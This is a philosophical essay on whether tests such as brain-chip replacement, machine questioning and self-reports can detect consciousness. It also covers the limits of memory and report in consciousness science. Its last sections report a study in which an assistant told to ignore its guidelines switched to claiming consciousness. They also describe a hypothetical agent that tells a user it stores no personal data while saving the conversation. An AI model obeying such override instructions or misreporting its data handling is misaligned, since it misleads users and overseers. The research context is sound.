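Schneider thinks people may some day replace ageing brain tissue with chips. She worries that someone whose whole brain had become silicon might keep saying she was conscious when she no longer was. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe her two reasons for this worry. First, carbon and silicon differ chemically in ways that matter for life, so the difference might matter for experience too. Second, people do much of their complex processing without experience, such as computing an object's shape from the light reaching the eye, and a chip might do all its processing that way.

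The test goes as follows:

1. Doctors temporarily suppress activity in a small region that contributes to some aspect of experience.
2. A chip takes over the region's work. It receives the signals that would have gone into the region and sends its own signals to the rest of the brain.
3. The subject, who is awake, introspects. Is her experience as full as before, or has part of it gone?
4. If she finds nothing missing, the doctors move on to the next region. If she reports a loss, they stop.

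In a 2016 blog post, Schneider gives the example of losing part of one's visual field, which she thinks a person would probably notice.

If the subject reports no loss, Schneider concludes that this kind of chip can support experience. A machine containing such chips might still not be conscious, because its parts could be organized in the wrong way. The result also applies to a machine only if its chips have the same material and design as those tested. A reported loss is less conclusive, because the engineers may have built a bad chip. Schneider would blame the material only after years of failed attempts to build a better one.

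She wouldn't believe an all-silicon person's claim to be conscious, but she would believe that claim from someone with a single small chip. She assumes that replacing one small part wouldn't eliminate intelligence or consciousness, so any loss should appear gradually and the person should be able to report it. Each chip therefore has to be smaller than the region that a given theory takes to be the basis of consciousness.

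### Questioning a machine

With the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, Schneider devised another test for machines that never had a biological brain. In the AI Consciousness Test, examiners use a chat terminal to ask a highly capable machine about life after death, for example, or whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. People grasp these ideas easily, and even young children can follow a film in which two characters swap bodies. Schneider thinks this is because they know firsthand what it is like to have experiences. The examiners keep the machine off the Internet and limit what it learns about consciousness, which excludes language models trained on ordinary human writing. If the machine still answers well, the best explanation is supposed to be that it has experiences.

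The machine has to know what "survive" means without knowing enough to fake its answers. Even if its designers manage this, Udell and Schwitzgebel doubt that good answers would do much to settle whether it has experience. A machine might associate not surviving with death, and death with sadness, and so answer that deletion would make it sad. Anyone who already suspected that a machine could converse well without experience could suspect that it gave this answer without experience too. The memory argument has little bearing on this test because the examiners don't ask the machine whether its experience has changed.

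### Four possible cases

The Chip Test does not establish whether the chip perfectly duplicates the tissue's function or whether the felt quality of the subject's experience has changed.

| Chip | Felt quality | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect duplicate | Unchanged | No change, which is true |
| Perfect duplicate | Changed | No change, which is false |
| Imperfect | Unchanged | No change, or a false report of change caused by a fault in the chip |
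| Imperfect | Changed | A true report of change, or no change if she misses it |

If the replacement is a perfect duplicate, the subject says that nothing has changed, whichever of the first two rows is true. We can predict her answer before the operation, so we learn nothing about felt quality from hearing it.

Schneider thinks chips and brains will always differ at a fine enough scale, though they might match at a coarser one. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's reasons for thinking a perfect silicon neuron may be impossible even in principle. A neuron's timing depends on the lengths of its branches. Its membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes through the membrane and acts on structures inside. Some changes build up in the cell for a long time before they affect its firing. A substitute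 that reproduced all this might have to be another neuron. If Cao is right, any real Chip Test would belong in the bottom two rows.

There, the subject may well report a change, but we would have to ask what caused it. Suppose the chip sends weak colour signals for the left edge of her visual field, and she says that colours there look washed out. If the engineers strengthen the signals and her complaint disappears, they have fixed a fault, and they learned nothing from her first report about whether silicon can support experience. If they try for years and she keeps complaining, they have learned that they can't reproduce what the tissue did. This counts against silicon as a basis for experience only if experience depends on the function they failed to reproduce.

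If two subjects had the same imperfect chip, faults included, but it supported experience in only one of them, the rest of each brain would still receive the same signals, so both subjects would say the same thing. Even in the bottom two rows, the report depends on how the chip functions. It is evidence about felt quality only if changes in felt quality tend to come with changes in function. Someone who thinks that experience has its own effects in the brain could expect this, because a chip without experience would not produce those effects. But Schneider worried that silicon might produce the same effects without any experience.

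### A real change that goes unreported

Suppose changes in felt quality do tend to come with changes in function that the subject could detect. She may still miss a real change if her record of what her experience was like before the chip is only a description or is too coarse.

We can use invented figures to work out how much this weakens the test. Suppose that before the operation, the experimenters think there is a 50 per cent chance that the chip will change the felt quality of red. Faults in the chip cause a false report of change 20 per cent of the time. A subject with a fine record reports a real change 60 per cent of the time, and one with a coarse record does so 25 per cent of the time.

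| | Change reported when there was one | Change reported when there was none | Probability that felt quality stayed the same, given a report of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect duplicate | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Imperfect chip, fine record | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Imperfect chip, coarse record | 25% | 20% | 52% |

With the fine record, a report of "no change" raises the probability that experience stayed the same from 50 to 67 per cent. With the coarse record, the probability rises only to 52 per cent, which hardly justifies an operation. A report of change is also weaker evidence when the record is coarse, because more of these reports are false alarms. After such a report, a real change is about 56 per cent likely with the coarse record, compared with 75 per cent with the fine one.

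The problem is worst for small changes, such as a shift from one red to another, and Schneider's procedure is likely to produce them. She wants small chips so that the subject stays trustworthy, but a small chip may alter experience too little for the subject to notice. If each chip slightly changed how red looks, and the subject compared each stage only with the one before, she could go through dozens of operations without reporting a change. Udell and Schwitzgebel similarly say that people sometimes fall into error more easily when it happens gradually.

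The doctors only suppress the original tissue, so they could switch it back on and let her compare the two states within seconds. This would help, though people's memory for a hue is already imprecise after one second. But if the reconstruction view is right and she recalls colours with the same region that the chip replaces, switching back would not help.

Schneider's example of losing part of the visual field may not avoid the problem. In the comments under Schneider's post, Schwitzgebel allows that the rest of the brain might notice at that moment that something had vanished, perhaps without relying on memory. But having no experience of a place is different from experiencing a gap there. People don't see a hole at the blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves it. The subject would have even less reason to suspect a loss, because the chip would still supply the information she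 needs to read letters and name colours in that part of her visual field.

### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel's main objection to the Chip Test would apply even if everyone had a perfect memory. People who trust an all-silicon person's report that she is conscious don't need the test. People who distrust it have to explain why they would trust her one chip earlier, when her brain was almost all silicon and she was saying the same things. Udell and Schwitzgebel call this the audience problem, because the people who see a need for the test have reason to doubt its results.

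Some philosophers hold that genuine introspection can't be mistaken. On their view, an all-silicon person without experience isn't introspecting when she says she is conscious. Some other process produces the words, and a sceptic can't tell at which stage of the replacement it took over. Other philosophers think introspection is an ordinary process that can go wrong. Suppose a chip replaces a region that normally supports the experience of thirst, and it sends the usual signals. The person carefully examines her experience and concludes that she is still thirsty. A sceptic about silicon has no reason to believe her.

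The two authors still see some use for the test, because replacing the brain gradually might reveal whether each chip reproduces the brain's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. That would interest people who think experience depends on organization at that intermediate level.

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel applies the audience problem to Chalmers's argument. The argument is meant for people who haven't decided whether Robot is conscious, and who therefore can't rely on what Robot says. Yet it requires them to believe Joe, who is halfway to being Robot and says the same things. They could extend their trust in Chalmers along the series to Joe, or extend their distrust of Robot back to him, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer either. He objects only to the argument, since he accepts a similar conclusion on other grounds.

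Schwitzgebel compares dancing qualia to looking at a red tree through a device that makes its light exactly like the light from a green tree. Even someone with excellent eyesight would, unsurprisingly, call the tree green. He also considers a version in which the switch replaces the part of the brain that introspects, so the subject lacks the "conceptual tools or memorial mechanisms" to notice the difference. He finds this no more absurd than failing to notice that one sees a slightly different shade of maroon after a blink. He admits that red and green differ far too much for coarse memory to explain the failure, but thinks the two failures are fundamentally alike. One important difference is that a better memory would help the subject notice only the change in maroon.

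The memory argument also gives people who aren't troubled by the audience problem a reason to doubt the Chip Test. The subject has to say whether she is as conscious as before, which is partly a question about her past. She could therefore be wrong even if nobody could be wrong about her own present experience and everyone in the series really did introspect.

### Sham chips and false memories

Schneider wrote her 2016 post in reply to Schwitzgebel, who had imagined a company called I,Brain. A customer tries an artificial brain and later uses the memories it leaves him to decide whether he was conscious during the trial. Schneider agreed that nobody should trust this test, since it would involve systematic deception. She then asked whether her own test could fail in the same way if a "sham qualia chip" falsely indicated to people that they were having an experience.

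She granted that a chip could fool someone about her visual experience but thought that making one would take a deliberate and expensive effort. Researchers would look for a genuine substitute first, and people would know if they had settled for a sham. She joked that the exception would be a "zombie dictatorship", and she proposed a global ban. Schwitzgebel wasn't sure that a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. A commenter thought that the difficulty didn't matter, because if a sham chip is possible at all, remembering an experience isn't sufficient evidence of having had it.

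Udell and Schwitzgebel's thirst example is a good answer to Schneider because it involves no deceit. The engineers honestly try to copy the signals that a brain region sends, and those signals lead people to say they are having an experience. If silicon can't support experience, a chip that copies the signals well is a sham chip even if nobody meant to build one.

False memories of experience might also be easier to produce than Schneider supposes, because nobody would have to fake the experience. Suppose the customer's artificial brain stores only the fact that he saw a red apple. After he returns to his biological brain, he recalls the apple and pictures it vividly. If memory works by reconstruction, his own visual cortex has supplied the red. He would sincerely say that he remembers how the apple looked during the trial, even if it hadn't looked like anything to him then.

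### Comparing two halves of the visual field

Surgeons could instead replace only the woman's right visual cortex with a chip, which would let her compare the old and new processing without remembering anything. Each side of the brain handles the opposite half of what a person sees. If she looked at the middle of a large red card, she would see the left half through silicon and the right half through neurons. If silicon made red look blue, she would see a blue half and a red half at the same time.

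Both experiences would be present at once, so a coarse or reconstructed record could not hide the difference between them. She should also spot small differences much better than she would from memory. The experimenters could measure her sensitivity by including some cards whose halves really did differ slightly.

But a brain compares two colours by processing signals about them. If the chip is a perfect duplicate, it sends the same signals the tissue would have sent, and the woman will say that the card is one even red whether or not its halves look different to her. If they do look different, she is wrong about two colours that she is experiencing at the same moment, like Joe with his two uniforms. The half-field test therefore makes it harder to defend the view that felt qualities can differ between functional duplicates, since its defenders can't blame this error on memory, but it doesn't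 show that such errors never happen.

With an imperfect chip, she might see a line down the middle of the card, for example because the chip's signals made the left half look 5 degrees closer to orange. The engineers could adjust the chip until she no longer saw the line, but then her final "no difference" would show only that they had used her reports to tune it well. They could instead set the chip with instruments before she saw the card. But the instruments would also measure signals, so if she saw no line, the experimenters would know that the signals matched well enough and would still have to assume that the felt qualities did.

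### Joining a machine to one hemisphere

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes replacing one hemisphere of a person's brain with a machine connected to the other. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the hemispheres, and each hemisphere then seems to see only its own half of the visual field. In an intact brain, the two halves form a single view. If the person saw the whole field, including the half that only the machine handled, Watanabe would conclude that the machine was contributing experience.

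The subject would mainly be asked whether she sees the whole visual field now, so she could answer without remembering an earlier experience. The test also eases the audience problem, because the hemisphere that answers would still be made entirely of neurons. A sceptic would therefore have much less reason to doubt that she is introspecting at all than in the late stages of the Chip Test.

However, the biological hemisphere would receive information about the machine's half of the scene only through the machine's signals. Those signals might lead her to say that she saw the whole field when she experienced only half of it. Or she might experience the whole field, with her biological hemisphere producing all of the experience from the machine's information. In both cases, the machine would have no experience of its own.

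A defender of the test could reply that the natural connection between the hemispheres carries too little detail for one hemisphere to produce the other's view. If the machine used an equally limited connection, a richly detailed view of its half would have to come from the machine. The reply is fair, but it assumes the subject is right about how much detail she experiences, and the virtual-reality experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

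A negative result would be hard to interpret too. Another commenter on Schneider's post suggested that a chip might support a consciousness that isn't the subject's own. Similarly, Watanabe's machine might have experiences that never join hers, and she would then report seeing only half the visual field. She would also need memory to say whether the machine's half of the field looked as it always had.

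### A prediction of growing depersonalization

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, are among the few critics of silicon consciousness who say what result of a replacement test would count against their view. They hold that experience is fundamental to reality and that only a living system, one that continually produces and maintains itself, can be a subject of experience. A silicon chip might copy everything a neuron does and still not be part of such a system.

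Bekkers and Ciaunica predict that a person's experience would fade as chips replaced her neurons, even though her behaviour stayed the same. To her, this might feel like growing depersonalization, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves and their bodies. Her thoughts would seem more and more "mechanized" or "foreign" until her experience ended. They say that unchanged behaviour and self-reports throughout a complete replacement would be evidence against their theory.

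They describe the chips as functionally identical to the neurons. If replacement preserves everything the person does and says, she will never say that her thoughts feel foreign. Their description of the experiment therefore guarantees the result they treat as evidence against their own view. They could avoid this by predicting that her behaviour would change, or by no longer treating her unchanged reports as evidence.

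Bekkers and Ciaunica find some support in the experience of amputees. Between 90 and 98 per cent feel a vivid phantom limb, and one user described an artificial limb as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". Artificial arms also work better and produce more natural brain activity when surgeons reroute living nerves to connect them. Bekkers and Ciaunica call this only a mild analogue, and it may be even weaker, because an artificial arm is far from a functional duplicate of a real one. It moves differently and gives its user much less feeling, which could explain why it seems foreign, whatever it is made of.

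The memory argument probably couldn't save the theory if someone came through a complete replacement and reported no change. The theory's defenders might say that she had become depersonalized so slowly that she forgot what it was like to feel normal. With perfect chips they wouldn't need this explanation, since her functional organization would already account for what she said. With imperfect chips it has some plausibility for the early stages, when each change might be too small to notice. But people with depersonalization do complain about it, and propositional memory should be enough to detect the change. Once her thoughts struck her as foreign, she could say so, and she would only have to remember that they hadn't seemed foreign before.

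The explanation fails completely for the last stage, when the person is supposed to have no experience left. If she says at that point that she sees a bright red apple, she is wrong about the present, and forgetting the past can't account for that. Bekkers and Ciaunica could say instead that her reports depend on her functional organization, whatever happens to her experience. But they would then have to give up the claim that unchanged reports would count against their view.

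If she did report growing depersonalization, it would support their theory only a little. People with entirely biological brains also suffer from depersonalization, so a fault in the chips could cause it. Experimenters might try to rule this out by giving other patients grafts of living neurons with the same faults. But if the faults were the same, both groups would make the same complaints, and if only the silicon group complained, the chips and the grafts must have differed in function as well as in material.

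## Reports as evidence in the science of consciousness

Replacement tests are still hypothetical, but consciousness researchers already depend on their subjects' reports. An experimenter can measure the light that reaches a subject's eye and the brain activity that follows, but usually has to ask her or have her press a button to learn whether she saw anything. If reports miss some changes in experience, theories tested against those reports may miss them too.

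### Experience and access

Block (1995) argues in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* that people use the word "consciousness" for two things. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Block says he can't define it without circularity, so he points to examples such as seeing, tasting and being in pain. A state is access-conscious, roughly, if the person can use its content in reasoning and in rationally guiding what she says and does. Block compares confusing the two to a mistake by seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence, who used a single word for heat and temperature. They found one heat source hotter than another when they tested whether it could melt paraffin, but cooler when they measured how much ice it melted.

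Block's main example is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet if an experimenter shows them a line there and makes them guess, they can reliably tell whether it is vertical or horizontal. They don't use this information in reasoning or planning. Several writers inferred that experience must serve to make information available for such uses. Block objects that these patients lack both experience and access in the blind area, so the case doesn't show that access requires experience.

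A person needs access to an experience to report it. Phillips (2018) explains in *The Methodological Puzzle of Phenomenal Consciousness* why this makes it hard to find out whether experience can occur without access. Researchers have to start from clear cases, but a report that shows someone had an experience also shows she had access to it, and a sincere "nothing" suggests she had neither. In 2012 Block bet that science would settle the question within ten years. When Phillips reviewed the evidence six years later, he found no consensus.

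He discusses an experiment in which people saw a set of tilted rectangles for a quarter of a second and then tried to detect a change to one of them in a new display. If a cue pointed to the place of that rectangle a second after the first set disappeared, before the new display came up, people did as well as if they had stored about ten rectangles. If the cue came only after the new display had appeared, they did only as well as if they had stored just under six. People may have experienced all the rectangles and lost most of them before they could report them. Or they may have stored many of them unconsciously, and the early cue saved one from being lost. Supporters of the two explanations can agree about what information the brain held at each moment and still disagree about how much of it people experienced.

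The same difficulty affects evidence for the opposite view. Sergent and colleagues found in 2013 that a cue given up to 0.4 seconds after a faint target made people less likely to say they had seen no target at all. They concluded that the cue had brought an unconscious target into experience. Phillips replies that the cue could equally have preserved an experience that people would otherwise have lost before reporting it.

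### Experiments without reports

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by not asking for reports. Frässle and colleagues showed a different image to each eye, so that people saw the two images alternately. They inferred which image a person was seeing from reflex eye movements and pupil size. They found activity related to the switches in frontal areas of the brain when people reported each switch, but only in areas further back when people just watched.

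Such experiments are good for separating brain activity that goes with experience from activity that goes with reporting it. They are less useful for deciding whether experience needs access. A person who is only watching could still say what she sees if asked, so she has access even though she makes no report. Phillips adds that the researchers subtracted the activity they recorded when the images on the screen actually alternated. This helps show what causes the switches between images, but it would also remove any frontal activity that people need to see either image.

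Eye movements don't replace reports completely either. Kleiner and Hoel (2020) point out in *Falsification and consciousness* that researchers first have to establish which eye movements go with which reports. Suppose the researchers find that the woman's pupils respond in a particular way whenever she says something looks red. If the look of red changes overnight but her pupil response and the word she uses stay the same, they will conclude that nothing has changed.

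Nicholas Shea has proposed a way to move beyond reports gradually. Researchers would begin with experiences that people report, look for other signs that tend to accompany them, and see whether these signs fall into one cluster or two. Two clusters might correspond to experience and access. Phillips answers that one of them might instead correspond to information that is ready to become conscious but isn't yet conscious. Even a clear result would therefore not settle the original dispute.

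### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel argue that reliance on reports creates a problem for nearly every current theory of consciousness. A theory predicts a person's experience from data about the inside of her brain, such as a scan. An experimenter infers her experience from other data, usually her report. If *o* stands for all the data from one trial, then pred(*o*) is the set of experiences that the theory allows and inf(*o*) is the experience that the experimenter infers. The trial counts against the theory if inf(*o*) is not in pred(*o*).

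Two systems, with data *o* and *o′*, might give the same report but differ so much internally that the theory predicts incompatible experiences for them.

1. The reports are the same, so inf(*o*) = inf(*o′*).
2. The predictions are incompatible, so pred(*o*) and pred(*o′*) have no experience in common.
3. The inferred experience can't be in both sets, so at least one of the two trials counts against the theory.

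Kleiner and Hoel call replacing one system with the other a substitution. If the internal facts can vary freely while reports stay the same, and the theory makes more than one prediction, a substitution exists for every possible report. Then either the theory is false or every inference from a report is wrong.

Their argument generalizes one that Doerig and colleagues made in 2019 against integrated information theory, which measures how conscious a system is by a quantity called integrated information. An engineer can take an artificial neural network whose signals loop back and "unfold" it into one whose signals only go forward, without changing its outputs. The theory assigns some consciousness to the looping network and none to the unfolded one, although both would give the same reports.

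A theorist could avoid substitutions by tying predictions to reports. On a behaviourist theory, for example, being conscious is just behaving as a conscious being does. The experimenter and the theorist then use the same facts, so they can never disagree. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the report data completely determine the data used for prediction, the theory is either already refuted or impossible to refute. They think this also applies to some versions of global workspace theory, on which a content is conscious when it is widely available within the brain.

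### A theory that predicts an unreported change

A substitution can also occur within one person. Suppose a theory says that the exact look of red depends on how fast certain neurons fire. Overnight the woman's neurons speed up slightly, and on Tuesday she says that the apple looks the same as before. The theory predicts a new look, but the experimenter infers from her report that the look hasn't changed. This mismatch refutes the theory only if her report is good evidence for that inference. If her memory kept only the fact that the apple looked red, a defender of the theory has a reason to reject the inference that doesn't depend on the theory itself.

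That defence works only for comparisons with the past, because forgetting can't explain a mistake about what she sees now. Appealing to propositional memory can therefore protect a theory's claims about slow or overnight changes in how things look, but it also makes those claims harder to test.

One reply to Kleiner and Hoel is that researchers should count only human reports. They object that this would make animal behaviour worthless as evidence, and that substitutions may be possible within human brains anyway, for example by magnetic stimulation. The first objection is weaker, because someone could accept a dog's yelp as evidence of pain and still distrust a machine built to copy another system's outputs.

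We might suspect that the argument proved too much if it worked equally well against theories of temperature. Kleiner and Hoel answer that physicists can measure the motion of particles in one way and temperature in another, whereas a person's physical state determines both her brain scan and her report. This contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because if the temperature of a gas is just the average energy of its particles, the particles determine the thermometer reading too. But if a thermometer sticks, physicists can check it against other kinds of thermometer. Someone who suspects that the woman's report has stayed the same while her experience changed can't check it independently, because researchers first calibrated every instrument for felt quality on reports.

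Ganesh (2020) replies in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that internal facts can vary without changing what a theory predicts. He considers two circuits that count to eight for a tollbooth, one with feedback loops and one without. They use different internal codes for the same step in the count. A theory based only on the abstract step would make the same prediction for both circuits, so swapping them wouldn't refute it.

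Ganesh is right about theories of this kind, but they may face the other half of the dilemma. In his examples, circuits that respond alike to every input have the same abstract states, which makes the theory hard to distinguish from one based on behaviour. Hoel (2025) develops this point in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, arguing that if a theory has the same implications for every program that turns the same inputs into the same outputs, then how a program works makes no difference to the theory. Chalmers's principle can distinguish between systems with the same outputs, because a giant table of ready-made answers could match a brain's outputs without sharing its fine-grained organization. Substitutions therefore remain a problem for a theory based on his principle.

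Kleiner and Hoel see two possible solutions. Reports might constrain the internal facts without fully determining them, though they know of no current theory or method of testing that achieves this. Or experience might affect the physical world in ways that physical facts alone wouldn't predict, and researchers could look for those effects. If that were true, a change in how red looks might change what the woman says about it.

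### Unregistered, forgotten or misdescribed

A report can miss a real change at three points. Suppose the apple shifts slightly towards orange while the woman is looking at it, and afterwards she says that nothing changed. Her experience may have changed without her registering the difference. She may have noticed the difference but forgotten it before anyone asked. Or she may remember it but describe it badly, for instance because she thinks the question is whether the apple is still red.

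The overnight case combines the first two failures, since the woman doesn't register the change because she has forgotten Monday's look.

| Remedy | She never registered the change | She registered it and forgot | She remembers but misdescribes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask immediately | No help | Helps most | Little help |
| Ask repeatedly and keep the answers | Helps if her answers shift without her noticing | Helps if an early answer comes before the forgetting | Helps if the questions vary |
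| Measure the brain | Can show a change in signals | May show an early response that later faded | Little help without a better question |

Immediate questions leave less time for forgetting, which is why researchers had colonoscopy patients rate their pain every minute. Repeated questions can also reveal a change that the woman never notices. Suppose that each day she rates how close the apple's red is to orange on a scale from 0 to 10. If her ratings rise from 2 to 6 over two weeks, the experimenter can see the change by comparing them, even if she says each time that the apple looks the same. But as with the pain ratings, the numbers may stay the same if the looks of red and orange change together.

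To reduce misdescription, researchers need better questions more than faster ones. In an experiment by Ward and colleagues, people briefly saw rows of coloured letters and then chose among four answers, from no sense of colour to a clear sense of each letter's colour. Most chose one of the middle answers, which described a general sense of colour without the colours of individual letters. A yes-or-no question would not have revealed this. But Phillips points out that people would give the same answers if they had experienced each letter's colour and failed to retain it, so the better question does not rule out the other two failures.

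Brain measures are most useful for changes that people don't register, provided researchers know how large a change in brain activity matters. They could learn this by showing people two reds side by side, which places little demand on memory, and measuring how much the activity differs when people can barely tell the reds apart. If the woman's response to the same apple then shifted by several times that amount between Monday and Tuesday, that would be fairly good evidence of a change she couldn't report. However, like the test that compares two halves of the visual field, this method has to assume that things look the same when the brain signals match.

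### Self-reports from language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can produce fluent sentences about their own experience. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asks when such sentences are evidence for what they describe. For a sentence to be evidence, the word "I" must refer to the system that produces it, and the state it describes must help produce it. A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the second condition because it would sound the same in any weather.

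Šekrst studied small models whose training texts are public. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appeared in one collection of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It appeared about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues used to turn another model into an assistant. When Šekrst asked the finished assistant whether it was conscious, 23 of its 25 answers were denials. When the assistant was instructed to ignore its guidelines, 19 of 25 answers were claims to be conscious. Šekrst concludes that neither the denials nor the claims are evidence about experience. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, so larger ones might behave differently. But the results support Schneider and Turner's decision to exclude models trained on ordinary human writing from their AI Consciousness Test.

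Šekrst admits a self-report as evidence only if it stays the same when the question is framed differently and "I" refers to the system under every framing. Also, either developers must not have trained the system to use that wording by default, or the report must depend on an internal state that researchers can identify without relying on such reports. To show this dependence, researchers would have to alter the state, ask the same question and see whether the report changes.

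An experiment Lindsey published in 2025 partly meets this last requirement. As Šekrst describes it, Lindsey planted representations of known concepts in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and checked whether the model's self-reports reflected them. In Anthropic's Opus models, they did about 20 per cent of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false positives. The lack of false positives suggests that the models weren't just guessing, but Hoel, in the January 2026 version of his paper, thinks a shallow mechanism for detecting anomalies might explain the result. Even a perfect score would show only that the reports depended on the planted state, not that the state felt like anything. The test also concerned a present state, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could compare that state with an earlier one.

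Šekrst thinks human reports generally qualify as evidence, because they vary with the strength of a stimulus and stop under anaesthesia. The woman's report about Monday is less secure, because if she kept only the word "red", she would have said "no change" whichever red she had seen. At one point Šekrst requires the particular report to be sensitive to the state it describes, which would exclude hers. Elsewhere Šekrst requires only that the faculty behind the report be sensitive in general, which would allow it. The stricter requirement seems better for comparisons over time, since someone who reliably reports how things look now can still be unreliable about how they looked yesterday.

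Hoel goes further and argues that current language models aren't conscious. A giant table of answers could match a model's outputs, and no informative theory would count the table as conscious. So replacing the model with the table would refute any such theory that counted the model as conscious. He thinks humans may escape this argument because they keep learning, so a fixed substitute would stop matching them. His conclusion assumes that the true theory of consciousness is testable. Anyone who thinks the look of red could change without a trace has reason to doubt that assumption.

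### Agents that remember through text

A language model agent combines a model with software that stores and retrieves notes and operates other programs. According to Perrier and Bennett (2026) in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, the model keeps no internal state from one call to the next. The software has to rebuild the agent's identity each time by supplying text. The agent's memory is therefore close to purely propositional. If a company replaced the model but kept the notes, the agent might describe itself just as it had before.

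Perrier and Bennett argue formally that stable self-description can hide a less stable state. Suppose an agent's identity consists of a role and a safety rule. The software supplies the role at even-numbered steps and the rule at odd-numbered ones. Each part is active once in every pair of consecutive steps, so the agent scores 100 per cent on what they call weak persistence. It scores zero on strong persistence, which requires both parts to be active at the same step. The agent could correctly answer separate questions about its role and its rule without ever applying both to one decision.

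In another of Perrier and Bennett's examples, an agent assures a user that it never stores personal data while its software is saving the conversation to disk. They haven't measured how often real agents fail in these ways. They recommend recording which parts of an agent's identity are active at each step and comparing that record with the agent's answers to repeated questions about itself.
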